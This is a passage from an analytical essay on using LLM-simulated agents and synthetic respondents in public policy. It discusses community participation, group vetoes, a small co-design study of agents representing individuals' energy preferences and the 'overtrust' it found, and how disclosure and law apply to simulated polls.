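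Another argument for participation is that people who live in a community may notice false assumptions that technical reviewers miss. There is also a democratic argument. A decision about who should pay for roads involves conflicting interests, which residents and their representatives can debate. If officials present the decision as the result of a simulation, power moves to those who understand the model.

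These reasons are strong when a government wants to help. In the deportation example, however, participation could make things worse, because immigrants who corrected the agents' mistakes would be improving a tool that would be used against them. In that case, they need control over whether anyone builds the simulation and how officials use it. A government that wants to deport them is unlikely to grant this, so their protection would have to come from courts, legislation or developers who refuse the work. Even a simulation that immigrants helped to build for a housing programme could become dangerous under the next government, so their agreement should cover particular uses as well as data collection.

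### Who speaks for a group, and can it refuse?

The transport office could choose participants from established organisations, which are easy to find, but a drivers' association may represent its most committed members better than the average driver, and a council of immigrants may include few people without legal status. The office could instead select residents at random, as South Korea did for its panel on nuclear reactors. This prevents the best-organised group from dominating, but a random panel of 100 people would on average include only one member of a group that makes up 1% of the population. The office would need to recruit additional members of small groups that the charge could seriously harm.

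A simulation should also represent disagreement within a group. The Hadza in large and small camps made different offers in the ultimatum game, so a spokesperson from one camp could honestly reject agents that accurately reproduce the other camp's behaviour. Participants should therefore be able to record their disagreements, and the operator shouldn't force them to approve a single description.

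Another question is whether a group may veto findings that are accurate but unwelcome. Luo and colleagues treat any divergence between a model's outputs and a community's reports as a failure of the model, which is too strong. Suppose simulated landlords reject a fifth of applicants because of their foreign names, while a landlords' association insists that its members never do this. If a field experiment with matched applications supports the simulation, the city should believe the experiment. Luo and colleagues have marginalised communities in mind, not landlords, but members of any community can misremember what they did or be embarrassed to report it.

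A better rule would treat a divergence as a reason to investigate, using evidence that neither the developers nor the group controls. Until the investigation is finished, officials should not present the simulated result as established. This rule would still help the immigrants whom the housing office turned away, because their reports would lead someone to look beyond the office's records.

A group can have a good claim to refuse a simulation of its members without having any authority over whether the results are true. Immigrants could reasonably object to a simulation for planning deportations even if they agreed it was accurate. Landlords who object because a simulation might expose illegal discrimination have a much weaker claim. The strength of the claim depends on what the operator could do to the group and what the group might be trying to hide, so giving every group a veto would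 protect powerful groups as well as vulnerable ones.

### Can participation create too much trust?

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tested whether people can judge agents that represent them as individuals. Twelve people in the United Kingdom first completed a survey on their values, personality, household and home. GPT-5 turned each person's answers into a description, which the person corrected and extended in an interview of about an hour. Participants then compared their own answers to three questions about household energy with the agent's. If the two differed significantly, the model updated the description and tried again.

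Afterwards, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. Comparing the answers gave a less favourable result, because some agents supported and opposed nearly the same proposals as their owners, but others were almost completely wrong. The agents did best where most participants agreed with each other, so the personal description mattered less.

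The agents' errors also followed a pattern. Participants sometimes neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but their agents always took a side, and usually took it more strongly. One proposal was to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power is available. Whenever a participant and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour. The agents emphasised the benefits for the electricity grid, while participants worried about needing the car urgently. No single participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one agent.

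Fell suggests several reasons why participants trusted their agents. The interviews usually ended after the agent had given a good answer, and people may like something more when they helped make it. They may also accept general statements, especially flattering ones, as descriptions of themselves. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine".

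The study makes overtrust plausible but does not show that participation caused it. It had no comparison group of people who received a finished agent without helping to design it, and such people might have trusted their agents just as much. Participants also gave their ratings without seeing how the agents had answered the new questions. Twelve people are too few for reliable percentages. Fell points out that people's own answers on unfamiliar topics can change, so some of the apparent errors may reflect unstable opinions.

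Participation did have benefits. Some participants corrected agents that had wrongly assumed they would support cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households. Most were happy to give general permission for future uses if they were told about each one and could opt out. People's approval is good evidence that they accept being represented, but poor evidence that the agent will represent them accurately on a new question. An operator needs to test acceptance and accuracy separately, and could show participants how their agent did on questions it had not practised, alongside the pattern across all agents. The same caution applies when a community panel approves a simulation after seeing a few convincing examples.

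### What disclosure and law can settle

Disclosure solves the simplest problem in the Axios case. If every report of Aaru's findings had said that the respondents were simulated, readers could have decided how much to trust the findings. Disclosing the target would also help, because readers who know that a 52.5% majority refers to all adult residents can ask about weekday travellers.

But disclosure depends on honesty. In August 2026 a polling firm admitted that it had faked results in two prominent election races and called this a "short-term social experiment", as Neal Rothschild (2026) reports in *Synthetic everything is warping America*. According to PBS, *The New York Times* and FiftyPlusOne had left the firm's polls out of their data because important details about the methods were missing. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, acknowledged that the polls might have been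 included if the firm had invented plausible answers to her questions. Disclosure rules make such fraud harder, but only an independent check of the underlying records can expose a firm that lies carefully.

A disclosure can also get lost when others repeat a result. Heartland Forward disclosed the simulation in its own summary, but the local Axios story left this out. A label inside the claim, such as "88% of simulated adults", would be more likely to be repeated than a note at the end of a document.

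Complete and honest disclosure does not establish that the operator chose the right target. The transport office could publish every prompt and error rate and still simulate the wrong people. Someone with the authority to set the charge has to choose the target, preferably before seeing the results, and answer for that choice.

Courts can sometimes make officials answer for such choices. Luo and colleagues point out that American law already offers remedies when policies place the heaviest burdens on protected groups, but only if someone can trace the decision to an identifiable person or organisation. If a simulation's developer, its client and the officials who used it can each blame the others, a night-shift worker who wants to challenge the charge may not know whose decision to contest. A public record of who chose the population, and why, would help the worker begin a challenge, though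 a court would still have to decide whether the choice was lawful.
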